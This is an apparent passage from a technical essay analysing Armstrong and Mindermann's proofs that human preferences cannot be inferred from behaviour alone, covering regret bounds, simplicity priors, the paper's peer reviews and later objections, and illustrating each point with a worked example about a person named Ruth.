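|---|---|---|
| Books the class | 0 | 2 |
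| Leaves the evening free | 2 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2, as the proof requires. Either fixed choice can lead to a regret of 2, the most that rewards between −1 and 1 allow for one decision. The coin has an expected reward of 0 in both cases, and so an expected regret of 1. In a single decision like this, only a fair coin lowers the worst-case expected regret to half the maximum. A program that books the class 70% of the time, for example, has an expected regret of 0.6 if she wants the class and 1.4 if she doesn't.

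With more decisions, the same problem arises for any program that always takes the same action in the same state. Ruth's reward might be −1 for whatever the program does and 1 for everything else. As long as every state offers an alternative, the program then does as badly as possible at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann's policies are all fixed in this way, so the worst-case regret for them is higher than the bound of one half. In their introduction, they call the potential regret "near-maximal", which is more than the bound proves but is correct for fixed policies.

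Randomizing also helps less when there are more options. If the program has to choose one of ten activities for Ruth, and she might want any one of them and hate the other nine, the best it can do is pick at random. With a one in ten chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and its regret is 1.8 out of a possible 2. In general, the worst-case regret with n options is at least 2(1 − 1/n), which is half the maximum only when n is two.

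Everitt and colleagues recommend a more practical use of randomness called quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random among options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. They found that it can make an agent more robust when states with high rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Unlike Theorem 11, this result requires an assumption about the world.

### Why watching Ruth doesn't help

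So far the program has not used Ruth's behavior. Suppose she has booked the class herself whenever she could. We would expect this to rule out some of the worst cases.

By the first half of Theorem 1, every reward is compatible with a person's behavior, so the worst-case regret over the compatible rewards is the same as over all rewards. A program that copies her is therefore no safer than one that does anything else. For example, if she books classes that she hates, a program that books them for her has a regret of 2.

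An assumption about Ruth's planner changes this. If she is greedy, she books the class only when she likes it at least as much as a free evening. Booking it for her then has a regret of 0 under every remaining reward. The proof fails because it requires both R and −R to remain possible, and assuming a greedy planner rules out one of them whenever she has a preference.

If the program also allows for her being anti-greedy, both rewards are possible again and the full bound applies. Two planners are enough to restore it here, so a program can rule out almost every planner and still gain nothing if the ones it keeps come in opposite pairs.

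Everitt and colleagues proved a similar result about sensors. In their Theorem 16, the designers know that only a few states are corrupt, that many states have high rewards, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. The agent treats sensor readings only as evidence about the true reward, so it has no reason to seek out a faulty sensor for its own sake. Suppose ten states might be corrupt. After visiting them all, the agent settles in the one its beliefs favor. The same readings could come from a world in which that state is worth only 0.1 and another is worth 1, with faulty sensors in those two states alone. In that world, the agent loses 0.9 at every step afterward.

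The proposed remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from other states. For example, a robot might be in a house with two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, where at most one room corrupts the readings taken inside it. If the robot can judge a room only by standing in it, and reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true values could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If it can judge both rooms from either room and reads (0, 1) each time, those must be the true values, because any others would mean that both rooms were corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, observing a state from more than 2q different states settles its value by majority vote.

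This works well when a sensor is faulty, but it doesn't obviously help with Ruth. If she watches television out of habit when she's tired, an observer will see the same habit from every viewpoint. Everitt and colleagues recognize this and suggest that irrational humans probably require different assumptions.

### Worst cases and likely cases

The bound gives the size of the worst case but not its probability. Suppose Ruth's friends are 99% sure that she wants the class and think there is a 1% chance that she wants the opposite. By their estimate, a program that always books the class has an expected regret of 0.02, while one that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1. The coin halves the worst-case regret but makes the expected regret 50 times as large, so few people would choose it.

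Armstrong and Mindermann write that without assumptions about a person's rationality, all attempts to optimize her reward are "essentially futile". A reasonable opinion about how likely Ruth is to book classes she hates is such an assumption, and anyone who holds one can do much better than the bound, at least in expectation.

But that opinion can't come from her evenings alone, because every compatible account predicts them equally well. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such accounts to a joke theory of gravity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Believing in the angels wouldn't change how an engineer builds satellites, but programs that act on different accounts of what a person wants may treat that person very differently.

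A reader of the post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and would rather not, but can't wake up without it. A program that inferred this preference correctly would help the person cut down. By the same kind of reasoning, a program could conclude that the person is making a mistake by not taking heroin, since people who try heroin tend to behave as if they want more. Nearly everyone would give the heroin account a tiny probability, but the bound doesn't discount it for being unlikely.

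### Who proved it first

Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS submission presented the bound as a new theorem with its own proof. One of the three reviewers objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved it as Theorem 11. The submission called the two results analogous, but the reviewer couldn't see how they differed, since the statement and assumptions looked exactly the same, and asked what the new proof improved.

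The authors replied that the earlier setting was unrelated to reward inference. The reviewer rejected this, because the earlier paper is about whether an agent can infer the true reward, and added that applying the theorem to human preferences couldn't have taken much work.

The reviewer was right about the bound, though "exactly the same" slightly overstates the similarity, because planners and sensors differ. The earlier proof already paired each explanation with its mirror image, and Everitt and colleagues also came close to the application. They listed people who systematically choose badly as one source of corruption, and they remarked that their theorem could be adapted to agents that learn from a supervisor's actions.

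Armstrong and Mindermann left the separate proof out of the published version and credited the bound to Everitt and colleagues. The reviewer had advised them to put less emphasis on this part of the paper and more on their claim that simplicity doesn't help, which the reviewer considered the main new contribution.

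## The first simplicity proof and its reviewers, 2017 to 2018

Ruth's friends can accept that her evenings fit every reward and still prefer their own account because it seems the simplest. In his October 2017 post, one copy of which is titled *Humans have no values*, Armstrong wrote that he too had first expected simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, to help pick out the right planner–reward pair. He then gave a short proof that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the intended one.

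### From the policy to a pair in a few lines

The forum theorem covers four alternatives to the intended pair: the indifferent, rational, anti-rational and negated pairs. Each is either simpler than the intended pair or differs from it in complexity by a constant that doesn't depend on the intended pair.

Suppose someone has written a program for the friends' account, with Ruth's wish to exercise and her habit of watching television when she's tired. A short extra routine applies the planner to the reward and so produces her policy. A few more lines then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann used pseudo-code to make this point in their preprint, and a version for Ruth could look like this:

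```
policy(state):
    if state = rested: return exercise
    if state = tired:  return television

INDIFFERENT PAIR
planner(reward):       return policy
reward(state, action): return 0

RATIONAL PAIR
planner(reward):       in each state, take the action with the highest reward
reward(state, action): return 1 if action = policy(state), otherwise 0

ANTI-RATIONAL PAIR
planner(reward):       in each state, take the action with the lowest reward
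reward(state, action): return -1 if action = policy(state), otherwise 0
```

For a real person, the first routine would be enormous, but the other lines would stay the same. The negated pair is even easier, because it only requires adding two minus signs to the friends' program.

All the detail of Ruth's routine is in the planner for the indifferent pair and in the reward for the rational pair, so the two pairs have nearly the same total complexity. A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* remarked that the intended planner could be complex while the intended reward was fairly simple, and that finding the reward would be enough. That may well be true of people, but a search for the simplest reward would return the zero reward, which fits any behavior when paired with the indifferent planner.

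The constant in the theorem is a problem because a small relative difference in length can make a large difference in probability. Suppose the extra lines for the indifferent pair take 200 bits. If the friends' program is a million bits long, the indifferent pair is at most 0.02% longer. Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 200 bits longer is 2²⁰⁰ times less probable. The forum theorem allows a gap of that size in the friends' favor.

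Armstrong soon argued that the intended pair probably needs a longer program than the indifferent or rational pair, at least in any reasonable programming language. The indifferent pair contains Ruth's policy and almost nothing else, and the rational pair adds only a brief definition of a maximizer. The intended pair also determines how far each action falls short of the best one, which for a human being includes every bias and mental shortcut. In *Reward learning summary*, a digest of his posts, he concluded that a simplicity prior can push an observer away from every reasonable pair. He based this on an estimate of how much information each pair contains and hadn't yet proved it.

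A reader of the digest proposed a prior that favors success instead of brevity. It gives more weight to planners that earn a higher average reward across randomly drawn reward functions, with simpler functions more likely to be drawn. The reader called this an evolutionary prior, reasoning that planners that usually earn high reward are more likely to exist.

In a simplified version applied to Ruth, each entry in her reward is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. In any one state, the greedy planner then earns 4/9 on average, the indifferent planner 0 and the anti-greedy planner −4/9. The friends' planner earns 4/9 when she's rested and 0 when she's tired, and its mirror image earns −4/9 when she's rested and 0 when she's tired. The prior would therefore favor the friends' planner over its mirror image, a distinction that a simplicity prior can barely make. It would also favor the neighbor's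 planner over the friends', because the neighbor's planner never makes mistakes and no planner can score higher. The prior is itself an assumption about planners, of the kind Armstrong argued was unavoidable.

### A theorem that counts programs

In their December 2017 preprint, Armstrong and Mindermann turned both forum arguments into theorems, numbered 5.1 and 5.2. These were Theorems 7 and 8 in the version the NeurIPS reviewers later read.

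K again stands for Kolmogorov complexity in some fixed language. The first theorem assumes that a single constant C satisfies all of these conditions:

- K(p, R) ≤ K(p) + K(R) + C for every pair, so joining a planner to a reward costs at most C bits.
- The greedy planner and the zero reward each take at most C bits.
- K(p_π) and K(R_π) are each at most K(π) + C, so turning the policy into an indifferent planner or a matching reward costs at most C bits.
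- K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + C for every pair, so the two minus signs cost at most C bits.

The anti-rational pair needs the most steps. With g for the greedy planner, the conditions give

K(−g, −R_π) ≤ K(g, R_π) + C

≤ K(g) + K(R_π) + 2C

≤ K(R_π) + 3C

≤ K(π) + 4C

The rational pair doesn't need the minus signs, so it takes at most K(π) + 3C bits, as does the indifferent pair. If the policy takes 1,000,000 bits and C is 100, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,400 bits.

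Theorem 5.1 concerns a collection of N compatible pairs that includes the three degenerate pairs. For any whole number m from 1 upwards, if N is greater than 2 to the power K(π) + 4C + m, the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest N/2ᵐ members of the collection.

The proof only has to count short programs. The first condition is realistic in languages where a computer can tell where one program ends and the next begins. Such a language has at most 2ⁿ programs of n bits or fewer. In the example, at most 2 to the power 1,000,400 pairs can be as simple as the degenerate ones. If m is 10, the collection contains more than 1,024 times that number, so the degenerate pairs are among its simplest 0.1%.

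Even if a pair is in the simplest 0.1%, an enormous number of pairs could still be simpler, and raising C from 100 to 200 multiplies that number by 2⁴⁰⁰. The theorem also applies only when there are a huge number of compatible pairs. When Ruth's reward entries could only be −1, 0 or 1, she had about 2¹⁶⁶ compatible pairs, too few for the theorem to apply if C is 100. Letting rewards take any value between −1 and 1 removes this shortage, because the indifferent planner fits all of them.

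A more basic weakness is that the same count works for any pair that has a program, including the intended one. If the friends' account took 1,050,000 bits, it too would be in the simplest 0.1% of a large enough collection. Theorem 5.1 therefore gives no reason to think that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the intended pair, or even about as simple. The forum proof was more useful because it compared the degenerate and intended pairs directly, and the revised proof of 2018 returned to that method.

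### The bias function

The second theorem does make the comparison. For this, Armstrong and Mindermann needed something that anyone can calculate from a planner–reward pair but not from the policy alone, and they chose the shortfall in immediate reward:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max over a of R(s, a)

The first term is the reward for the action the person takes in state s, and the second is the highest reward available in that state. B is 0 when she takes the most rewarding action and negative when she doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann printed "argmax" in place of "max", but argmax gives the best action, which can't be subtracted from a number. The values they then give match the formula with max.

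For Ruth, the formula gives:

| Pair | B when rested | B when tired |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Indifferent | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Rational | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Anti-rational | −1 − 0 = −1 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| Negated intended | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

For each of the three degenerate pairs, B has the same value in every state, so a very short program can compute it. This holds for any policy as long as every state offers a choice. In the intended pair, B varies with Ruth's lapses, and for a real person it could vary in very complicated ways.

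B is only a rough measure of bias because it ignores the future. Someone who spends an evening at the dentist to avoid toothache later has a negative B that evening, although she has made no mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even a perfectly rational planner would often not take the action with the highest immediate reward. This doesn't harm the proof, which needs B to be complicated but doesn't need it to measure irrationality accurately.

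Theorem 5.2 keeps the conditions of the first theorem and adds two more:

- K(p(R), B) ≤ K(p, R) + C for every pair, so anyone with a program for a pair can produce both its policy and its B for at most C more bits.
- K(π, B) > K(π) + 5C for the intended pair, so its B adds more than 5C bits to the policy.

From these it follows that

K(ṗ, Ṙ) ≥ K(π, B) − C > K(π) + 5C − C = K(π) + 4C

Each of the three degenerate pairs takes at most K(π) + 4C bits, so the intended pair is more complex than all of them. In the example, the policy takes 1,000,000 bits and B must add more than 500, so together they take more than 1,000,500 bits. The intended pair then takes more than 1,000,400 bits, while each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,400.

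The proof is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the second condition, which fails for Ruth. Under the friends' account, her B is −1 whenever she watches television and 0 whenever she exercises. Someone who already has her policy can write this down in one short line, so B adds far fewer than 500 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to her, but that doesn't make the friends' account simpler than its rivals.

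For any person, B also can't add much more than the length of the reward, because a short program can calculate B from the policy and the reward by looking up the action in each state and subtracting. If a person wanted something very simple and pursued it with many different biases, those biases would make her policy long but would add little to B once the policy was known. So the condition depends more on how complicated people's wants are than on how irrational people are, although their irrationality was the informal reason for expecting the condition to hold.

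### The reviews

The NeurIPS reviewer who had traced the regret bound to Everitt and colleagues called the claim about simplicity "novel and important" but found three faults in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

The first objection was that Armstrong and Mindermann had assumed the condition on B without justifying it. This is the most serious of the three objections, and it is sound. The conclusion follows from the condition in three lines, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can doubt the condition instead. They had supported the condition only with the informal remark that a reasonable pair has a lot of structure that the simple pairs lack, such as biases, mistakes and forward planning.

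The reviewer also thought the factor of 5 looked contrived to make the proof work. It does come from the proof, but it isn't suspicious. Building the anti-rational pair takes up to 4C, and calculating the policy and B from the intended pair takes another C. 4C would have been enough to show that the intended pair is more complex than just the rational and indifferent pairs.

The third fault, which affects both theorems, was the lack of an upper bound on C. A larger C makes the condition on B harder to meet and weakens the counting result exponentially. The same C also has to be large enough for every condition at once. The reviewer's request for upper bounds was fair, since without them nobody can tell whether the theorems cover any real case.

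A rough estimate suggests that C needn't be very large. A greedy planner fits in 44 characters of Python, or 352 bits at eight bits per character. If C were about that size, B would have to add more than 1,760 bits, or 220 characters. A full account of what a person wants surely takes more than two or three sentences, so human wants are probably complicated enough to meet the condition. But that complexity isn't sufficient, because the shortest program for the policy might already contain the reward, in which case B would add almost nothing. The dispute of 2019 was about a possibility of this kind.

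The reviewer expected the central claim to hold but wanted more rigorous support for it. The authors' reply explained why B should be complex, and the reviewer found the explanation convincing and raised the score. The conference's page for Armstrong and Mindermann's paper lists the reviews and a supplement but not the reply, so other readers can't judge the explanation.

Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behavior without experimental evidence, and noted that no human performs a task in it. This objection doesn't apply to the degenerate pairs, which anyone can build from any policy, human or not. It is a stronger objection to Theorem 5.2, because whether the intended pair is complex depends on what people are like. An experiment would be hard to design, though, since no program can compute K in general and people would first have to agree on the intended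 pair.

The same reviewer thought the authors were arguing that nobody can explain human preferences rationally. Their argument is closer to the opposite, since the rational pair explains every policy without any mistakes. The reviewer made a stronger point in saying that researchers already knew that regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions during training, gives good performance without guaranteeing the true reward. That is a reasonable defense of programs that imitate people, but not of one meant to correct Ruth's mistakes.

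The remaining reviewer rated the paper excellent and did not object to the condition. They were puzzled by B at first, and understood its purpose only when it dropped out in the last step of the proof. B, which appears in neither the claim nor the conclusion, is used to show that the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks.

Shah reposted Armstrong's argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* for readers who work on machine learning. He added that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to other kinds of regularization, although he thought it suggested that they would fail too.

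Armstrong and Mindermann dropped both theorems before publication. They replaced the count with a proof that the degenerate pairs have close to the lowest complexity possible for a compatible pair. They reduced the claim that the intended pair is more complex to a conjecture, although they still wrote in the introduction that they would show it.

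## The revised proof of 2018: degenerate decompositions are close to the simplest

As in Armstrong's forum proof, a few extra lines can turn a program for the friends' account of Ruth's evenings into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. The same lines can be added to the end of the shortest program for any compatible pair, including the simplest, so each degenerate pair needs a program at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair's.

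Armstrong and Mindermann used this idea in the proof they published in 2018. In their preprint, they had counted how many pairs might be simpler than the degenerate ones. In the 2018 proof, they instead measured the distance in bits between the degenerate pairs and the simplest compatible pair, whichever pair that is. The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the argument is in the definitions.

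### Six basic operations

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with six operations that a programmer should be able to write briefly.

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward R | the pair (greedy, R) |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
| f₆ | a policy π | the reward R_π, which pays 1 for following π and 0 otherwise |

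The 2018 paper gives reasons to expect that the four operations can be written as short programs. The first attaches a zero to a planner. The second searches for the action with the highest reward, which in most languages requires a loop, a comparison and somewhere to store the best action so far. The third gives a planner a reward, the only kind of input that planners take, and the fourth adds two minus signs. The third and fourth are the one-line constructions that produced the degenerate pairs.

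Chaining these steps together gives four composite operations, each of which turns one planner–reward pair into another.

| Composite operation | Steps, in order | Result for a pair with policy π |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | f₃, f₅, f₁ | indifferent pair (p_π, 0) |
| F₂ | f₃, f₆, f₂ | rational pair (greedy, R_π) |
| F₃ | f₃, f₆, f₂, f₄ | anti-rational pair (−greedy, −R_π) |
| F₄ | f₄ | negated pair (−p, −R) |

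F₁, F₂ and F₃ all start by computing the pair's policy and discarding everything else. F₁ therefore turns the friends' account and the neighbor's into the same indifferent pair.

### Reasonable languages

Write K_L(p, R) for the length of the shortest program in the language L that outputs the pair (p, R). Armstrong and Mindermann define the F-complexity of L as

max over all pairs (p, R) and all four Fᵢ of [K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)]

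The F-complexity of a language is the largest number of bits that any of the four composite operations can add to the complexity of any pair. A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c. For example, if F₃ adds 150 bits to some pair and no operation adds more to any pair, the language is c-reasonable for every c of at least 150.

F-complexity can't be negative, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in a footnote using F₄. Negating a pair twice restores it, so if the first negation lowers its complexity by 20 bits, the second must raise it by 20. They give this as a reason for including F₄ in the definition, but F₁ would have been enough, because it leaves the indifferent pair unchanged and so adds 0 bits there.

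A maximum over all possible pairs sounds impossible to find, but an upper limit on it is easy to get. Whoever can add the same few lines to the end of any program knows that the operation never costs more than those lines. In Python, the four operations could look like this:

```
F1:  q=p(R)
     p=lambda R:q
     R=lambda s,a:0

F2:  q=p(R)
     p=lambda R:lambda s:max(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a))
     R=lambda s,a:a==q(s)

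F3:  q=p(R)
     p=lambda R:lambda s:min(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a))
     R=lambda s,a:-(a==q(s))

F4:  q,S=p,R
     p=lambda R:q(lambda s,a:-R(s,a))
     R=lambda s,a:-S(s,a)
```

Here A is the list of actions, and the program before these lines must define p and R and leave the names q and S free. The four additions take 35, 75, 78 and 62 characters, counting line breaks but not labels or indentation. At eight bits per character, the longest takes 624 bits, so Python is c-reasonable with c = 624 for programs written this way. A more compact character encoding would lower this figure.

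### The two propositions

Armstrong and Mindermann also use c to define closeness. Two pairs have comparable complexity if their complexities differ by at most c bits. A pair is among those of lowest complexity in a set if its complexity is within c bits of the simplest member's.

Proposition 7 states that, for a c-reasonable language L and a person with policy π, the indifferent, rational and anti-rational pairs are among the pairs of lowest complexity compatible with π.

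To prove it, let (p*, R*) be the simplest compatible pair and m its complexity. Because p*(R*) = π, applying F₁ to this pair gives (p_π, 0), and therefore

K_L(p_π, 0) = K_L(F₁(p*, R*)) ≤ K_L(p*, R*) + c = m + c

The indifferent pair is compatible with π, so it can't take fewer than m bits. Its complexity is therefore between m and m + c. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the rational and anti-rational pairs.

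The argument doesn't require knowing m or identifying the simplest pair. That pair could be the friends' account, the neighbor's account or one nobody has thought of.

Proposition 8 concerns the mirror image. In a c-reasonable language, if (ṗ, Ṙ) is compatible with π, then (−ṗ, −Ṙ) has comparable complexity. F₄ turns each of these pairs into the other, so

K_L(−ṗ, −Ṙ) ≤ K_L(ṗ, Ṙ) + c and K_L(ṗ, Ṙ) ≤ K_L(−ṗ, −Ṙ) + c

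Together, the two inequalities mean that the complexities differ by at most c. This holds for every pair, however sensible or absurd.

A made-up example shows how tight these limits are. Suppose the shortest program for everything Ruth would ever do is 1,000,000 bits long, applying a planner to a reward takes 50 bits, and turning a policy into any of the degenerate pairs takes at most 100.

Adding 50 bits to a program for any compatible pair turns it into a program for Ruth's policy. No program for the policy is shorter than 1,000,000 bits, so every compatible pair takes at least 999,950 bits. Each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 150 bits of the simplest compatible pair, or about 0.015% of its length. If double negation also adds at most 150 bits, the language is c-reasonable with c = 150.

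### How much the definition assumes

The proofs are short because the definition of a c-reasonable language already includes most of what they conclude. The definition requires that negating a pair never adds more than c bits, and Proposition 8 applies that requirement in both directions. The only idea Proposition 7 adds is that F₁, F₂ and F₃ depend only on the policy, so they produce the same degenerate pairs from the simplest compatible pair as from any other compatible pair.

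The NeurIPS reviewer's complaint that the old proof assumed too much can therefore also be made about the new one, but the new assumption is much easier to check. It is about programming languages instead of people's biases, and anyone can test it by writing the extra lines. To dispute it, a skeptic would have to name a sensible language in which applying a function, finding a maximum or adding a minus sign takes a long program.

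The reviewer had also asked for an upper bound on the constant, but the published version doesn't give one. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it is c-reasonable for a c that seems "intuitively low enough". The Python lines suggest that c can be a few hundred bits, which is low compared with the length of any plausible description of a person.

Ruth's friends could also ask why a reasonable language must express the four composite operations briefly. Those operations produce exactly the pairs that the theorem is about, so a language that expresses them briefly is bound to give those pairs low complexity. The best answer is probably that ordinary languages meet this requirement although nobody designed them to. Programmers use maxima and minus signs for many purposes unrelated to what Ruth wants.

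### Languages that favor one account

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their informal claim, that some degenerate pairs are simpler than the intended one, is false in some languages. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the intended pair and every other pair requires an extremely long program.

The other programs needn't be long. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), starts with an ordinary computer and a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a second computer that prints the million tosses if its input is 0, and if its input is a 1 followed by a program, runs that program as the ordinary computer would. The million tosses now have a one-bit program, and every other program is one bit longer than before.

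Ruth's friends could do this with their account of her. Their account would then take one bit, while the degenerate pairs would take at least 999,951. Before anyone has seen Ruth do anything, a simplicity prior based on this language gives the friends' account a weight of about one half and its rivals hardly any. The neighbor could build another language that did the same for the neighbor's account.

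The trick shows up in the language's F-complexity. F₁ turns a one-bit pair into a pair of at least 999,951 bits, so the friends' language is c-reasonable only if c is at least 999,950. Proposition 7 still holds for this language, but it places the degenerate pairs only within a million bits of the simplest pair, which is a weak result.

A definition of a natural language that doesn't mention planners and rewards would be more convincing. Müller tried to find one by asking how easily computers can imitate each other, reasoning that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. His second computer needs only a 1 in front of the input to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary computer needs the million coin tosses as extra data to imitate the second.

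Müller turned this into a random walk among computers. Feeding a universal computer a random bit can make it behave like another computer from then on, and the next bit can turn that one into a third. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the natural computers would be the ones it visited most often. Müller proved that it doesn't settle for the set of all computers. He constructed an endless sequence of computers, each more certain than the last to turn into its successor, so the walk can follow the sequence forever and never return. He compares this to a computer virus. The walk does settle for some restricted sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set.

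Müller also argued that other attempts to remove the dependence on the language must fail in principle. If a computer seems natural, relabeling its outputs gives another computer with an equally good claim to being natural. Five years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) wrote in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there was "no answer in sight". They considered requiring short translators to and from some reference language, but pointed out that somebody would then have to choose that language.

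In most uses of a simplicity prior, the choice of language matters less as data come in. Leike and Hutter note that when a program predicts a sequence of bits, changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, so the program recovers from a poor choice after enough mistakes. An observer of Ruth can't recover this way, because a compatible pair never makes a wrong prediction and so never loses any advantage it started with.

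Leike and Hutter found a related problem in AIXI, an idealized agent that learns about its environment using a simplicity prior and acts on its predictions. They built a prior that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from a given routine brings zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields a tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its prediction.

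The size of the translators also matters. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, warn that the constants between programming languages vary so widely that they strongly affect the value of K. If translating between two languages takes 500 bits, the friends' account could be 150 bits shorter than the indifferent pair in one language and 150 bits longer in the other. This doesn't affect Proposition 7 in languages where c is small, but among those languages, the order of the pairs near the minimum may depend on which one the observer uses.

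### What a gap in bits is worth

In the example with c = 150, Proposition 7 allows the degenerate pairs to be 150 bits more complex than the simplest pair. Each extra bit halves a pair's weight under a simplicity prior, so a pair with 150 extra bits is about 10⁴⁵ times less probable than the simplest one.

Suppose the indifferent pair takes 1,000,060 bits. The friends' account could then have any of the following lengths:

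| Length of the friends' account, in bits | Difference from the indifferent pair | Odds between the two |
|---|---|---|
| 999,950 | 110 shorter | about 10³³ to 1 for the friends |
| 1,000,050 | 10 shorter | 1,024 to 1 for the friends |
| 1,000,070 | 10 longer | 1,024 to 1 against the friends |
| 1,050,000 | 49,940 longer | about 10¹⁵⁰³³ to 1 against the friends |

In the first row, an observer with a simplicity prior would be almost certain that the friends are right and the indifferent pair is wrong. The proposition limits the friends' lead, here to 150 bits, but not how far behind they can be. With the Python lines, where c is 624, it allows odds of up to about 10¹⁸⁸ to 1 in the friends' favor.

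Nobody can settle the matter by measuring the lengths. An appendix to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains that one can keep improving an upper bound on K by running all programs in parallel and noting the shortest that produces the right output. But adding c bits to any upper bound for the friends' account gives an upper bound for each degenerate pair. If the friends shorten their program by 5,000 bits, their neighbor can add the same few lines to the shorter program.

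Proposition 8 has the same limitation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from it that complexity does not distinguish a reasonable reward from its negative, but the proposition shows only that the two planner-reward pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits. If the minus signs add 20 bits, a simplicity prior could still favor the friends' account over its mirror image by about a million to one.

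Their conclusion is still more plausible than the proposition alone makes it. Suppose the friends' program contains the instruction to take the action with the max reward when Ruth is rested, and rewards of 1 for exercise and 0 for television. Replacing "max" with "min" and swapping the 1 and the 0 gives a program in which Ruth prefers television but chooses wrongly on rested evenings. The new reward is 1 minus the old one, which is equivalent to negating the old reward because adding a constant doesn't change what anyone prefers. The two programs are exactly the same length, so simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

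A more general argument, which isn't in the paper, uses the choice of language. For any language L, we can define a language L′ in which each program outputs the negative of the pair it would output in L. Each pair is exactly as complex in L′ as its mirror image is in L. So if the friends' account is 20 bits simpler than its mirror image in L, it is 20 bits more complex in L′.

L′ also has the same F-complexity as L, because negation exchanges the rational and anti-rational pairs and leaves the indifferent pair unchanged. So the two languages are equally reasonable by Armstrong and Mindermann's definition. The minus signs that L′ puts in front of everything are not a reason to call it perverse, because in L′ the programs of L seem to have the extra minus signs, much as with Müller's relabeled computers.

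Proposition 7 puts all three degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity without ranking them, but one can still be far more probable than another. If the Python lines were the shortest way of writing them, the indifferent pair would be 40 characters, or 320 bits, shorter than the rational pair, and so about 10⁹⁶ times as probable. The choice of pair matters for a program that is supposed to act on Ruth's behalf. If it uses the indifferent pair, it rates all its actions as equally good for her. If it uses the rational pair, it does what she would have done, and if it uses the anti-rational pair, it does the opposite whenever she has only two options.

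Other pairs are close to the minimum. In the Python version of the indifferent pair, the reward is a single 0. Replacing it with `a=="tv"`, which gives 1 for television and 0 for anything else, adds six characters, or 48 bits, and the pair still fits everything Ruth does. A reward for exercise, abbreviated to two letters, also adds 48 bits. The friends believe she wants one of these rewards and the other is its opposite, but the two are equally simple when paired with an indifferent planner.

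In their conclusion, Armstrong and Mindermann write that an observer with this kind of simplicity prior would end up endorsing degenerate pairs. Proposition 7 doesn't establish this, because it leaves open whether the intended pair is simpler or more complex than its rivals. The claim also requires the intended pair to be more complex than the simplest pair by some margin. In the example, the friends' account would have to take more than 1,000,100 bits to be guaranteed to be less probable than every degenerate pair, and about 10 bits more to be a thousand times less probable.

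## Is the intended decomposition more complex? The 2018 conjecture and the 2019 objection

Ruth's friends can accept the whole of the 2018 proof and still hope that simplicity is on their side. The proof puts the degenerate pairs within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, but that simplest pair could be the friends' own account. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this unlikely and stated their view as Conjecture 9:

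In a reasonable language, the complexity of a reasonable planner-reward pair (ṗ, Ṙ) that fits a human policy π is not close to the lowest among all pairs that fit π.

The 2018 paper doesn't prove that the intended decomposition is more complex. It calls its arguments for the conjecture mostly qualitative, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable planner-reward pair. Anyone who had one could probably write a program to search for the best-fitting pair, which would mostly solve the original problem.

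In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that their arguments leave open what he named the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. Suppose again that the shortest program for everything Ruth would do is 1,000,000 bits long. If the hypothesis is true, 999,950 of those bits describe what she wants and how she goes wrong, and the last 50 apply her planner to her reward. A program for the indifferent pair would then be slightly longer than the friends' account, because it would start with the same 999,950 bits and add a few lines.

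This is consistent with the 2018 proof. Armstrong agreed in his reply that the result about the degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the claim that the intended pair is more complex.

The hypothesis and the conjecture could both be false. If the friends' account were 20 bits longer than the simplest pair, it would be too long for the hypothesis to hold and too close to the minimum for the conjecture to hold. A simplicity prior would then favor the simplest pair over the friends' account by about a million to one, so the prior would favor their account only if something very close to Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true.

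### Putting a number on every bias

Armstrong and Mindermann's first argument is that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe. They cite a 2004 study of anchoring by Dan Ariely and colleagues, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A planner has to specify the size of this effect, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do so for one individual instead of an average over a sample. Because a planner–reward pair can be used to calculate the person's regret in every state, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reasonable pair must contain a great deal of numerical detail about bias, whereas the same calculation for a degenerate pair gives a trivial answer.

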